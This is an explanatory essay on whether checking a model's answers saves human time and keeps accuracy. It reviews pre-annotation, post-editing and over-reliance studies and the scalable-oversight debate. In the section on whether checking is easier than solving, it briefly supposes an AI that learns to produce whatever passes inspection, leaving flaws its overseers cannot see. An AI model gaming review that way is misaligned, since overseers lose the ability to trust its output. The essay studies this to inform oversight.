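# Checking a model's answer instead of solving the problem: what it does to human speed and accuracy

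## Checking an answer and producing one: terms, costs and a worked calculation

People who work with a language model often check answers instead of producing them. A translator receives a machine's draft, or a programmer receives a patch, and decides what to keep. Researchers study whether checking takes less time than doing the task unaided, and whether it leaves mistakes that the same person would not have made alone. AI safety researchers are also interested in checking because they expect people to supervise AI systems whose work would take far too long to redo.

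A word problem from *Adieu Bias*, a psychology paper on the intuitions of French speakers, illustrates the parts of the job. A park holds 140 adults and children, and there are 100 more adults than children. How many children are there? Suppose a language model answers 40. People are tempted to give the same answer. They seem to subtract 100 from 140 and stop there, which amounts to solving 100 + x = 140. But if there are x children, there are x + 100 adults, so the right equation is 100 + 2x = 140, and the answer is 20.

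**Solving from scratch** means producing an answer without seeing a model's answer. In this example, the solver sets up the equation and gets 20 without seeing the model's 40. This is the baseline for measuring any gain or loss from using the model.

**Checking** means deciding whether a *candidate answer*, here an answer from a model, is right. For example, a park has 140 people in it, with 100 more adults than children, and the candidate answer for the number of children is 40. That would mean 140 adults and 180 people in total, so 40 is wrong. The check takes two additions and no equation, but it doesn't produce the correct answer, which is 20.

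**Correcting** means turning the wrong answer into a right one after the check. The checker can discard the answer of 40 and start again, or can use the result of the failed check. The total was 40 too high. Each child removed requires removing one adult as well, to keep the difference at 100, and this lowers the total by 2, so 20 children must be removed.

Shane Frederick, the psychologist behind a well-known puzzle of the same form (a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball), thought that correcting an error in such puzzles took almost no extra effort once it was noticed. *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* quotes him: "catching [the] error is tantamount to solving the problem". The paper also examines whether the puzzles test plain numerical ability as well, in which case some people could see that an answer is wrong and still fail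 to correct it. In longer tasks, fixing an error can clearly take much more time than noticing it, as when anyone can see that a program crashes but the repair may take an afternoon.

**Over-reliance** is accepting a model's wrong answer where the person would have done better alone. **Under-reliance** is rejecting or ignoring a right answer, as when somebody whose first guess is 40 rejects a model's correct answer of 20. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, define over-reliance more loosely and count every wrong answer that a person fails to correct. The difference matters on hard items, because their count includes cases where the person would have been wrong anyway and accepting the model's error did not make the result worse.

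**Anchoring** is the tendency of a later judgement to shift toward an answer seen first. In the park problem, a checker who has read 40 might subtract 100 from 140, get 40, and take this as confirmation, although the subtraction only repeats the mistake.

### How long it takes

Let *s* be the time to solve an item from scratch, *c* the time to check a candidate answer, *f* the time to fix a wrong one after the check, and *p* the probability that the candidate is right. A person who catches every error spends *c* on each item and *f* on the wrong ones, so the expected time is

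*c* + (1 − *p*)*f*

A task longer than the park problem might have *s* = 20 minutes, *c* = 8 and *f* = 15, which are invented but plausible figures. If the model is right 70% of the time, the expected time is 8 + 0.3 × 15 = 12.5 minutes, a saving of 7.5. If it is right only 20% of the time, the expected time is 8 + 0.8 × 15 = 20 minutes, the same as working alone. Below 20%, using the model is slower.

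The average combines right and wrong answers, which have opposite effects here. A right answer takes 8 minutes to approve and saves 12, while a wrong one takes 8 minutes to check and 15 to fix, for a total of 23, which is 3 more than solving the problem unaided. At *p* = 0.7, the whole gain therefore comes from the right answers. A wrong answer saves time only if *c* + *f* is less than *s*, which here requires a fix of under 12 minutes. That is a fairly demanding condition, because the wrong answer has to shorten the remaining work by more than the 8 minutes spent checking it.

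If a wrong answer is useless and the person has to start over, then *f* = *s*, and checking saves time only when *p* exceeds *c*/*s*, here 40%. If checking took nearly as long as solving, at *c* = 19, the model would have to be right more than 95% of the time.

### Missed errors look like speed

All of this assumed a perfect checker. Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of wrong answers that the checker catches. The checker then pays for a fix only on those, and the expected time becomes

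*c* + (1 − *p*)*df*

With *p* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.5, the average time per item falls from 12.5 minutes to 10.25, but the checker misses half of the model's errors, so 15% of the final answers are wrong. Over a hundred items, this careless checker saves 225 minutes by not making fifteen corrections that would have taken 15 minutes each. Readers of a study that reports only time cannot tell this checker from a skilled one.

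A similar pattern appears when people work without a machine. *Slower is not always better* reports that people who solved the bat-and-ball puzzle correctly took longer than those who gave the tempting wrong answer.

Checkers also reject right answers. Let *u* be the share of right answers that the checker overturns, and suppose that reworking one also takes 15 minutes. The expected time is then

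*c* + [(1 − *p*)*d* + *pu*]*f*

With *u* = 0.1, this adds about a minute. Accuracy doesn't change if the person reaches the right answer again during the rework, but if they replace it with a wrong one every time, another 7% of all answers will be wrong.

The table compares these cases with a person who works alone and gets 80% of the items right. It assumes that anyone who catches an error corrects it.

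| Way of working | Minutes per item | Final answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Solving from scratch, 80% right | 20 | 20% |
| Checking, all errors caught | 12.5 | 0% |
| Checking, half of the errors caught | 10.25 | 15% |
| Checking, half caught, a tenth of right answers overturned | 11.3 | 15% to 22% |

In the third row, the person with the model gets 85% of answers right, against 80% alone, and takes about half as long. Yet on the items the model got wrong, this person gets half right, but would get 80% right alone, assuming those items are no harder for people than the rest. This is over-reliance, and the rise in overall accuracy hides it. Detecting it requires a separate measure, *accuracy on model errors*, which is the share of items the model got wrong that the human gets right.

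*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) gives some idea of how high *d* and *u* are in practice. In its first experiment, 359 people answered seven short reasoning puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. Two thirds of them could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had set up to return either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random and with equal confidence. Participants who consulted it went against its wrong answers 20.2% of the time and against its right answers 7.3% of the time. With these rates as *d* and *u*, and *p* = 0.7, the formula would give about 9.7 minutes per item, with 24% of the answers wrong from missed errors alone.

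This calculation is only an illustration. The puzzles took much less than twenty minutes, participants chose when to ask, so the rates cover only the times they wanted help, and those who rejected a wrong answer did not necessarily find the right one. Still, the effect on accuracy was large, even counting the items on which participants did not consult the chatbot. They got 45.8% correct without the chatbot, 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Those with access were also more confident (77% against 65%), although the chatbot was wrong about half of the time, so a checker's confidence is a poor guide to *d*.

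The detection rate can rise, however. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and also followed correct advice slightly more often. Because the experiment changed pay and feedback together, their effects cannot be separated.

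Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that people skip checks because they weigh the effort of engaging with the task against the effortless option of agreeing. If verifying an answer takes about as much effort as doing the task, many will simply agree. They tested this with mazes and a simulated AI that proposed an exit, sometimes with an explanation. The explanations reduced over-reliance on hard mazes, where following them was much less work than solving the maze, but made no difference on easy ones. Over-reliance also fell when the explanations were easier to follow and when correct answers paid more.

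So *c* and *d* depend on each other, although the formula treats them as independent. The longer a check takes, the more tempted people are to skip it. Worse, a person whose employer counts finished items saves *f* minutes with every error they miss.

### What a wrong answer might be good for

A wrong candidate answer could still leave the person better off than a blank page, for at least three reasons.

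Refuting an answer may narrow the search for the right one. *Adieu Bias* gave participants four options for the park problem (10, 20, 40 and 60). Somebody who refutes 40 and then guesses has a one in three chance of being right instead of one in four. With only two options, refuting one shows that the other is correct, so *f* is practically zero. Results from true-or-false tasks may therefore make checking a model's answer look better than it would on open-ended tasks.

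A wrong answer may contain reusable parts. For example, a solution can have the right equation but an error in the last line that takes seconds to fix. In the formula this is a low *f*, the most obvious way for *c* + *f* to drop below *s*.

A proposed answer also gives the person a definite claim to refute. "Is it 40?" is an easier question than "how many?", because the person can put 40 into the conditions and see whether it satisfies them. Similarly, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that confirming a bug somebody points out is much easier than finding it.

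But reading the answer takes time, whether or not the answer is any good, and it can anchor the person to that answer. An anchored checker may miss the error, which lowers *d*, or may catch it but spend longer patching a bad approach than a fresh start would have taken, which pushes *f* above *s*. People do hold on to their own first answers. Andrew Meyer, who studied the bat-and-ball puzzle with Frederick, told CUHK Business School that first conclusions can be "very sticky", even when simple logic contradicts them. This doesn't establish whether people hold on to a machine's answer as firmly as to their own intuition.

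These are all hypotheses, and they predict opposing effects. If the reusable-parts hypothesis is right, a wrong answer should save time when it is nearly right and waste time when it is wrong from the first step. Anchoring predicts that people do worse on items the model gets wrong than they would on the same items without the model's answer. An experiment can test both if it includes a group who solve from scratch and reports results for right and wrong candidate answers separately.

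### Human time as the scarce resource

The time it takes to check an answer matters in AI safety because of *scalable oversight*, the search for methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not fully evaluate unaided. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris (2024) describes an AI that takes a great many actions. People could understand any one of them if they spent long enough on it, but they don't have time to do that for every action. He thinks this case is more central than the usual picture of an AI that does things no human could ever understand. The aim is then to get better judgements for the same amount of human time, or equally good judgements in less.

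In one example from the discussion beneath the post, an AI submits a change to a software project. The reviewer has to rate the change and decide whether it does harm, for instance by opening a security hole. That takes some knowledge of the code base, the tests and the purpose of the change. A team could probably investigate any single change thoroughly, but not thousands, so it has to set a budget per change. That budget determines how subtle a problem the team will catch.

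On the earlier figures, forty hours of human time produce 120 answers from scratch, or 192 checked ones if the checker catches every error. With *d* = 0.5 they produce 234, about 35 of them wrong. Progress in Shlegeris's sense would mean lowering *c* without lowering *d*, or raising *d* without raising *c*. Going from 192 to 234 doesn't qualify, because it trades quality for quantity along the same curve. Proposals such as written critiques, or debate between two AIs before a human judge, aim to improve *c* or *d* in this way.

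Shlegeris points out that people's verdicts often serve as training data. If more capable models learn more from each verdict, developers might do best to collect far fewer verdicts and spend much more on each, which would make slow, careful checks affordable. He also distinguishes throughput from latency. A reviewing team may produce too few verdicts for its budget (throughput), or it may produce enough but too late, leaving an AI agent idle while it waits for approval (latency). The formula covers only throughput.

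### Is checking easier than solving?

In the example, *c* was smaller than *s* by assumption. Many hopes for scalable oversight depend on this being true in general. Leike, then at OpenAI, listed the claim that evaluation is easier than generation as one of his reasons for optimism in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022).

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* sorts tasks by how much easier they are to check than to do. A sudoku takes long to solve and moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, because checking means adding them again. Some claims are harder to check than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people. Preparation can make a task easier to check. With an answer key, or a thorough set of tests for a program,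 each further check takes very little effort, though somebody has to make the key or write the tests first.

One of Wei's examples of an easy check is a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to build, while any layperson can quickly see whether it works. The objectors dispute cases like this. A layperson can see that the photos load but can't easily tell whether the site leaks passwords.

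John Wentworth, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), argues most forcefully against the view, which he attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that verifying solutions is generally easy. Wentworth expects that if he researched in depth any one of the things he has bought for his house, such as his keyboard, fridge or desk, he would usually find problems that matter to him and that would have been worth paying to avoid. He missed them when he bought it because he did not know what to look for. Since buyers do not notice such problems, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects that research handed over to AI systems would also come back bad in ways that the people receiving it fail to see.

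The comments under the post include two harder cases. In the first, a contractor delivers a large piece of C code, and the customer wants to know that it does what it should and has no security holes. Some tools can prove this, but stating precisely what the code should do can take as much work as writing it. In the second, a hundred workers each contribute a part to an expensive one-off product. Even after the product fails, nobody can tell whether a given worker's part was good without a large and costly investigation.

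Computer science has an example of checking being harder than producing. It is easy to write a program that halts, but no general procedure can decide for every program whether it will. A commenter on Wentworth's post draws the everyday lesson that people who write something themselves can stay within what they understand, while a checker has to deal with whatever arrives. A checker may send back anything too obscure to judge, which protects against bad answers but also rejects some good ones, so *u* goes up.

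The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. The optimists compare *c* with *s* and say that judging a result of a given quality takes less work than producing it. The objectors are mostly worried about *d*. They have in mind flaws that the checker does not know to look for, which another hour of checking may not reveal.

A good reply to this is that a buyer who does not know what makes a fridge bad could hardly build a better one. A flaw that the person would have produced anyway doesn't count against relying on the model. Another commenter points out that buyers have limited time and only need the purchase to leave them better off. I think this reply works for ordinary errors, but it works much less well if the answer comes from a system that has learned to produce whatever passes inspection. The flaws that remain are then the ones the checker cannot see, and a person working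 alone would have had no reason to introduce them.

The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* takes a middle position, arguing that some kinds of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others and can be handed over to AI with more confidence. The same is true of tasks in general. Researchers can get evidence on the dispute for any one task by planting known flaws in candidate answers, giving checkers a fixed amount of time, and comparing the share of flaws they catch with the share people avoid when they solve the same items from scratch.

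## Correcting machine translations and pre-filled labels

Linguists began timing people at this kind of work around 1990. They wanted large collections of text with a grammatical label on every word, and labelling millions of words by hand is slow. A program could fill in the labels first, so that people only had to fix its mistakes. Labels that a machine fills in before a person sees the item are called **pre-annotation**. Translators do something similar in **post-editing**, where they correct a machine's translation instead of translating from the source text. A person who labels, checks or grades items in such a study is a **rater** (linguists usually say annotator).

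### The Penn Treebank

The Penn Treebank is a collection of over 4.5 million words of American English that a team at the University of Pennsylvania began to label in 1989. Each word has one of 36 part-of-speech tags, such as "singular noun" or "past-tense verb". At the start of the project, Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz compared two ways for raters to tag text, either by hand from plain text or by correcting the output of PARTS, a statistical tagger from AT&T Bell Labs. They published the results in 1993.

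Four raters with graduate training in linguistics each tagged four 2,000-word texts by hand and then corrected four others that PARTS had tagged. Half of the texts were fiction. The researchers measured errors against a carefully hand-corrected benchmark.

| Average | Tagging by hand | Correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per 1,000 words | 44 | 20 |
| Disagreement between raters | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| Tags that differ from the benchmark | 5.4% | 4.0% |

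The uncorrected output of PARTS differed from the benchmark on 9.6% of words. Correcting this output was more than twice as fast as tagging by hand, and the result was more accurate than either the raters or the program alone. Researchers use the term **complementarity** when a human and a machine together are more accurate than either alone.

The design favoured correcting somewhat. Every rater tagged by hand first, so they had more practice by the time they corrected. Their training had also consisted of fifteen hours of correcting and only six of tagging. These advantages could explain part of the 24-minute gap, but probably not all of it.

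The averages also give a rough idea of how many of the program's errors the raters caught. PARTS got about 96 words in 1,000 wrong, and about 40 were still wrong after correction. If the raters introduced no errors of their own, they fixed 58% of the program's errors and missed 42%; if they did introduce some, they fixed more. Working by hand, the same people got about 5% of all words wrong. Their error rate would probably be higher on the words a program gets wrong, since those are probably harder for people too. But the gap between 5% and 42% is large enough that the raters may well have accepted wrong tags they would never have chosen themselves, even though their corrections made the text more accurate overall.

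### How accurate the pre-annotation has to be

Marcus and colleagues tested a single program, but Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, tested eight versions of a part-of-speech tagger, which they had trained on 10 to about 38,000 sentences of the Penn Treebank. The worst version tagged 66.5% of words correctly and the best 96.4%. Two raters worked through other sentences from the same collection in a plain text editor and recorded how long each set of ten took. Both knew linguistics well, but neither was a native speaker of English.

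One rater took about 7.5 minutes to tag ten sentences by hand, and the other took 11.5. Both took about 2.5 minutes when they corrected the best tagger's output instead. A much worse tagger, trained on just 50 sentences and 81.6% accurate, helped nearly as much. The raters were significantly slower with the next version down, which was 66.5% accurate, than with the better ones.

Fort and Sagot explain this by splitting the work into reading and replacing, the *c* and *f* of the earlier formula. Reading a tagged sentence takes about the same time however good the tags are, while replacing tags takes longer when there are more errors. Once errors are rare, nearly all the time goes into reading, so a better tagger can save very little more.

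The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the threshold is weak. Ten of these sentences contain about 200 words, so the 81.6% tagger leaves about 38 wrong tags and the best one about 7. Even at two seconds per replacement, the difference would be about a minute on a job that takes two and a half minutes. Each rater did only two sets of ten sentences per tagger, so a difference of a minute could easily fail to reach significance. The threshold also marks the point where a better tagger stops helping, not the point where pre-annotation becomes slower than working from scratch.

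Reading can take up most of the job even when the machine makes no errors. Fort and Sagot describe an earlier study of biologists' assistants who read papers and entered protein interactions into a template. Perfect pre-annotation cut their time by just over a third, because they still had to read the papers, and imperfect pre-annotation cut it by a little under a quarter. In another study, six raters labelled the meaning of words in context, and the researchers found no direct time saving. Among labelling tasks, correcting part-of-speech tags seems to be a favourable case for pre-annotation.

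Accuracy did not follow the same pattern as time. The weaker of Fort and Sagot's raters improved from 94.1% to 97.1% with the best tagger. The stronger rater stayed at about 98% with the best tagger but fell from 98.1% to 95.8% with the 81.6%-accurate tagger. Fort and Sagot attributed those errors to lapses in concentration because they were so obvious, and both raters said they concentrated more without pre-annotation. Each comparison covers only 25 sentences, so a fall of 2.3 points is about a dozen words. Still, the stronger rater did worse with a machine's answers than without them, using a tagger that seemed almost as good as the best one when judged by time alone.

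A more recent study suggests that people partly adjust to this. *Pre-annotation Matters*, by Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff, compared three ways of pre-annotating an Alsatian dialect and found that raters adapted their correction effort to how good they thought the pre-annotation was. This helps when their impression is accurate, but if a tagger seems good and fails on one kind of word, raters would check those words too little.

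### Post-editing translations

A bad translation takes much longer to fix than a wrong tag. The translator may have to delete the sentence and type a new one, after spending time on the machine's version. Early results were therefore mixed. *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation* (Green, Heer and Manning, 2013) reviews several of them. In experiments from 1989 and 1990, post-editing took 7% less time on paper but 20% more on a computer screen. Those translators also had to speak their thoughts aloud, which slowed them down by almost a third.

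Companies later reported large time savings from post-editing. It cut translation time by 40% to 45% in a big trial at Adobe and by 74% on average at Autodesk. Autodesk's own staff also found fewer errors in the post-edited translations. At Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, post-editing saved time, but every translator made more errors. None of these companies reported whether the differences were statistically significant. At Adobe, some machine-translated sentences needed no changes and others needed complete retranslation, so a translator could lose time on many sentences and still save 40% on average.

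Green and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with professional freelance translators, 16 each for Arabic, French and German. Everyone translated the same 27 English sentences from four Wikipedia articles, two easy (on the 1896 Olympics and the flag of Japan) and two hard (on schizophrenia and the infinite monkey theorem). The researchers randomly chose which sentences each translator did unaided and which came with a Google Translate suggestion already in the text box. Translators could edit the suggestion, submit it as it was or delete it. To measure quality, the researchers had raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, compare the translations of each sentence in pairs.

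Post-editing was significantly faster in all three languages. It also improved quality in each, which surprised the researchers. The statistical model accounted for differences in how much each translator and sentence benefited, so a few fast people or easy sentences are unlikely to explain the result. The quality scores are weaker evidence than the times because the raters were not professional translators. They could see the source sentence and a reference translation, but they may have missed some of the same subtle errors of meaning that a post-editor misses in a fluent suggestion.

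Keyboard and mouse logs from the experiment show that unaided translators first paused to read, then typed a draft, then revised it. These phases disappeared when translators had a suggestion on the screen. They pressed far fewer keys, and pauses made up a larger part of the total time, as reading and deciding replaced much of the typing. The suggestions also influenced the wording of the final translations, though many still differed from the machine's.

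### The cost of an edit

Some errors in a task take longer to fix than others, and the Penn Treebank team took advantage of this. In the project's second stage, raters corrected the output of a program that put brackets around phrases. With the team's software, they could delete a wrong pair of brackets almost instantly, but adding a missing pair took much longer. The team therefore left in a class of brackets around adjectives, knowing that raters would have to remove many of them. This increased the number of errors but reduced the total time.

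Unnecessary labels are also easier to notice than missing ones. Fort found in earlier work that raters who mark names in a text tend to overlook the names that the machine left unmarked. Nothing on the page draws attention to them. A program that marks too much therefore makes errors that are easier to notice and fix, which helps the person correcting it as long as the extra marks don't take too long to read.

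The largest reported gain comes from *Corpus Conversion Service* (Staar, Dolfi and colleagues, 2018), an IBM Research paper on a system that converts PDF documents into structured data. Raters labelled the parts of each page as title, author, table, caption and so on by colouring them in, with a different colour for each label. This took an average of 30 seconds per page from scratch. After some pages, the team trained a model on the finished labels, and from then on raters started with pages the model had already coloured. The team retrained the model several times as labels accumulated. Its errors became rarer, and raters eventually worked ten times as fast.

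Conditions here were close to ideal for correcting pre-filled labels. Journals use the same layout on every page, so a model trained on a few hundred pages labels almost everything correctly. Annotators can see at a glance when a table has the colour for plain text, and they fix it by assigning another colour. If the tenfold gain applies to the 30-second average, a page takes three seconds.

The figure comes from the developers' own projects, however, without a control group or a separate check of the corrected labels. How much a person can notice in three seconds is an open question. When experienced Penn Treebank raters proofread sentences that others had already corrected, they got through about 4,000 words an hour. At that speed they found gross errors, but according to Marcus and colleagues they had no time to check, for example, whether they agreed with every decision about prepositional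 phrases. (In "she hit the thief with the umbrella", did she use the umbrella, or was the thief carrying it?)

### When raters share the machine's errors

Raters in the Penn Treebank experiment disagreed less when they corrected pre-filled labels. Researchers usually take agreement as a sign of quality because people who work independently are unlikely to make the same mistake. But when raters correct the same machine output, their labels are not independent, since they can leave the same machine error in place. If two raters each miss 40% of the machine's errors, and miss them independently, both will leave the same wrong label on 16% of the errors, and these will count as agreement.

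Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, measured how much corrected labels are biased toward the output of the program that drafted them. The task included part-of-speech tagging and dependency parsing, which means deciding which other word each word depends on and how. For example, in "you need help", "help" is the object of "need". The five raters were students with two months of training and several months of experience in this work, so they were harder to mislead than most raters.

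The researchers used 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one person labelled from scratch and a second reviewed those labels. A third person corrected the output of one program, Turbo, and a fourth corrected the output of another, RBG. The reviewer and the two correctors did not know whether the labels came from a person or a program. The result was three finished sets of labels for the same sentences. The researchers then scored both programs against each set by the share of words given both the right dependency and the right label for it.

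| Labels used as the answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, then reviewed | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The two parsers score equally well against an answer key that people wrote from scratch, but each has a clear lead when the key is its own corrected output. A developer who built a test set by correcting their own parser's output would conclude that it beats the other parser by three or four points, when there is no real difference. Both parsers also score two to three points higher on a key made from the other's output than on the key written from scratch, presumably because they make some of the same errors and raters leave those in too.

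The higher scores could mean that the corrected labels were worse, or that the programs were right where people working from scratch slipped. Berzak and colleagues therefore had the fifth rater compare the sets wherever they differed, again without knowing the sources. The labels made from scratch were preferred in 57% to 64% of cases. That share rose to 74% to 85% when only one of the two programs had proposed the competing label and a person had approved it, and fell to 52% to 58% when both programs had proposed it.

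This seems to contradict Marcus and colleagues, who found correcting more accurate. But the newer study put more human work into the set done from scratch. Two people worked on each sentence in that set and only one on each corrected set, so the study found that two people do better than one person and a program. The older benchmark may also have favoured the machine, because it came from the tags of the Brown Corpus, an earlier collection, and according to Fort and Sagot the tagger had been trained on it. Neither experiment shows whether one person makes more errors when correcting than when working from scratch for the same amount of time.

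Berzak and colleagues propose a compromise in which people correct the machine's label where several programs agree and work from scratch everywhere else. This keeps most of the time savings and hides the machine's answer where it is most likely to be wrong. Its weakness is errors that all the programs share, which are more common if the programs learned from the same data, as the two in this experiment did.

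Fort and Sagot noticed the same pattern on a small scale. Their stronger rater made scattered errors when labeling by hand, but the errors clustered when the rater corrected the best tagger's labels. The rater repeatedly left "adjective" on past participles, which was the tagger's habitual error. Errors that all go in one direction don't cancel out, as scattered errors tend to, when somebody counts how often a construction occurs or trains a new program on the data.

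### Planted errors in emissions figures

Newer experiments give more detail on which errors people miss. In the largest, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers in the United States checked figures from company reports. Each screen showed a table of greenhouse gas emissions and a claim such as "the 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI". Companies report emissions in three scopes: their own operations, the electricity they buy, and everything else along the supply chain. The worker had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers, not an AI, wrote all the claims, so they controlled which were wrong and how.

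Everyone saw the same ten tables. The first three claims were either all right or all wrong, to test whether first impressions of the AI matter. The results come from the other seven claims, four of which were wrong. Beck and colleagues call accepting a wrong figure undercorrection (1 − *d* in the earlier formula) and rejecting a right one overcorrection (*u*).

| Error in the AI's figure | Raters who caught it |
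|---|---|
| Typing error, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Real number from the table, but for another year or scope | about 77% |
| Number that violates the definitions printed on the screen | 31% |

Raters could find the first two kinds by comparing the claim with the table. The third required them to understand a rule, for instance that a figure must cover the whole company. Such rules can also lead raters to reject correct claims. Only 21% accepted a correct claim about BlackBerry, because seeing why it was correct required knowing about two methods of accounting for electricity.

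Raters spent an average of 54 seconds on a wrong claim and 55 on a right one. Fixing an error added practically no time, since it only meant copying a number from the table. Even so, the half of the raters who had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a claim rejected fewer claims than the half who only had to click "incorrect". They missed more of the wrong claims but also rejected fewer of the right ones, and as a result their accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), though the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group find errors and another fix them, so that nobody can save effort by overlooking a mistake.

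The first three claims made no difference to how people judged the rest. Neither did a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, for the most accurate 10%. Pay and feedback together did help in Shaw and Nave's experiment, but every correct answer there earned money. A small bonus that nine in ten people won't win is a weaker incentive, and this one came without feedback. A bonus also can't help a rater who doesn't understand the rule.

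Beck and colleagues conclude that raters' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than demographics did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the raters had answered a survey about AI and automation. The more sceptical raters caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more of the correct figures. But four of the seven figures were wrong, so anyone who tended to say "incorrect" would score well. If 95% of an AI's figures were right, the same habit would produce many needless corrections and could make the sceptics less accurate than the enthusiasts.

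Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment had no group that extracted the figures from scratch, so it can't show whether the AI's claims saved time or how much of the undercorrection was caused by relying on the AI. Someone who didn't understand the definitions would probably have chosen the wrong number without the AI too. The 18% who missed a typing error are a clearer case of over-reliance, because a person copying the number from a table would rarely make the same typing error.

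### Labels without a single right answer

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied labels that depend on interpretation. Online workers read excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccines, and decided which of 20 themes each excerpt contained, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. One group worked without help. The others saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, either as a list under the excerpt or as answers already highlighted. The study had 410 workers, including those in a smaller repetition with conversations from Boston. Five workers labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

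The researchers had expected the suggestions to make raters faster, but raters took longer with them. Raters without help took 54 seconds per excerpt, compared with 66 for those with highlighted answers, 78 for those with a list from GPT-4, and 91 for those with a list from Llama. In Boston, the time rose from 72 seconds to 84. Part of the increase comes from an extra question, which asked only the raters with suggestions how helpful the suggestions were. If raters spent twelve seconds on that question, it would account for the whole difference for the highlighted answers. They are less likely to have spent 24 seconds on it, so the GPT-4 list probably did slow them down. They still had to read the excerpt, then read the list and compare it with their own impression. In the formula, *c* was at least as large as *s*.

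The labels, however, changed a great deal. Without suggestions, the majority of raters chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 proposed, compared with 81% to 87% with suggestions. In the group with highlighted answers, all five raters agreed on 38% of GPT-4's themes, compared with 8% without help. Telling raters that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. Raters with suggestions were also more confident and felt that they understood the task better, but they did no better on test questions with a clear answer.

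This would affect anyone who used the labels for research. Without suggestions, the theme "basing decisions on data" appeared 4 times in 200 excerpts, the fewest of any personal reason for getting vaccinated. With GPT-4's list, it appeared 19 times and tied for second most common. A public health department might plan a different campaign because of that difference. The effect on evaluations resembles the one Berzak and colleagues found. GPT-4's agreement score with the human labels (where 1 is a perfect match) rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the humans had seen its suggestions, and Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

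We can't tell from the study whether the new labels were worse, because there is no correct list of themes. With 20 themes to consider, people may forget some, and a suggestion may remind them of one they agree with. It would help to score GPT-4 against the labels of people who had seen Llama's suggestions, as Berzak and colleagues did with their two parsers. If the suggestions reminded people of themes that fit, GPT-4's score should rise too. Either way, the new labels were no longer an independent check on the model that made the suggestions.

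### Short items and visible errors

In all of these tasks, a person can take in the whole item at once. A sentence, a page layout or a table of emissions takes a minute or so to look at, and everything needed to judge the answer is usually right next to it. Most fixes also change only one part of the answer, such as a single tag in a sentence, so a draft with several errors is still worth keeping. In a long calculation or a computer program, however, one wrong step near the beginning can invalidate everything after it, and each later line may look fine on its own.

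The raters could also have done the work without the machine, and most knew what a right answer looked like. The gains were largest for coloured page layouts and part-of-speech tags, where these conditions held best. Even so, people did much worse when an error was not visible on the page. In the emissions study, detection fell from 82% for a mistyped number to 31% for a number copied correctly from the table but wrong only under the definitions.

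## Finishing professional work from a model's draft

A legal memo or a new feature in a large program takes hours of work and has no answer key. Experts judge the result on accuracy, layout, tone and fit with what the client wanted, and they often disagree. Checking a draft can also take a long time, so it is less clear than with pre-filled labels whether the draft saves any.

### GDPval's estimate

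*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's benchmark of office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, based on their own work in 44 occupations. Each task is a request for a finished product such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or report, often with reference files. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared a model's product with a professional's without knowing which was which.

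The researchers also estimated whether an expert would save time by trying the model first. In their basic scenario, the expert asks for a draft, reviews it, and uses it if it is good enough. Otherwise the expert does the whole job from scratch. The expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

This is the formula from the first section with the model's own working time added, and with a fix that takes as long as the job itself. The values for GPT-5, the best OpenAI model they tested, come from quite different kinds of evidence:

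| Term | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| *H*, time to do the job unaided | 404 minutes | Reported by the expert who wrote the task, checked by other experts |
| *R*, time to review a draft | 109 minutes | Logged by software while graders compared products |
| *M*, time for the model to write a draft | about 4.5 minutes | Measured |
| *w*, share of drafts that are good enough | 39% | Share of comparisons in which graders preferred the model's product |
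| Time to fix a bad draft | 404 minutes | Assumed |
| Bad drafts that pass the review | none | Assumed |

The total is about 360 minutes, compared with 404 for an expert working alone. An expert with GPT-5 would therefore be 1.12 times as fast and save about three quarters of an hour on a job of nearly seven hours. The other ratios show how much of the model's apparent speed goes into reviewing and redoing (values below 1 mean a loss):

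| Model | Drafts preferred | Speed without review | Speed, one try | Speed, repeated tries | Cost, one try | Cost, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x | 0.90x | 0.53x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x | 1.06x | 1.22x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x | 1.13x | 1.47x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x | 1.18x | 1.63x |

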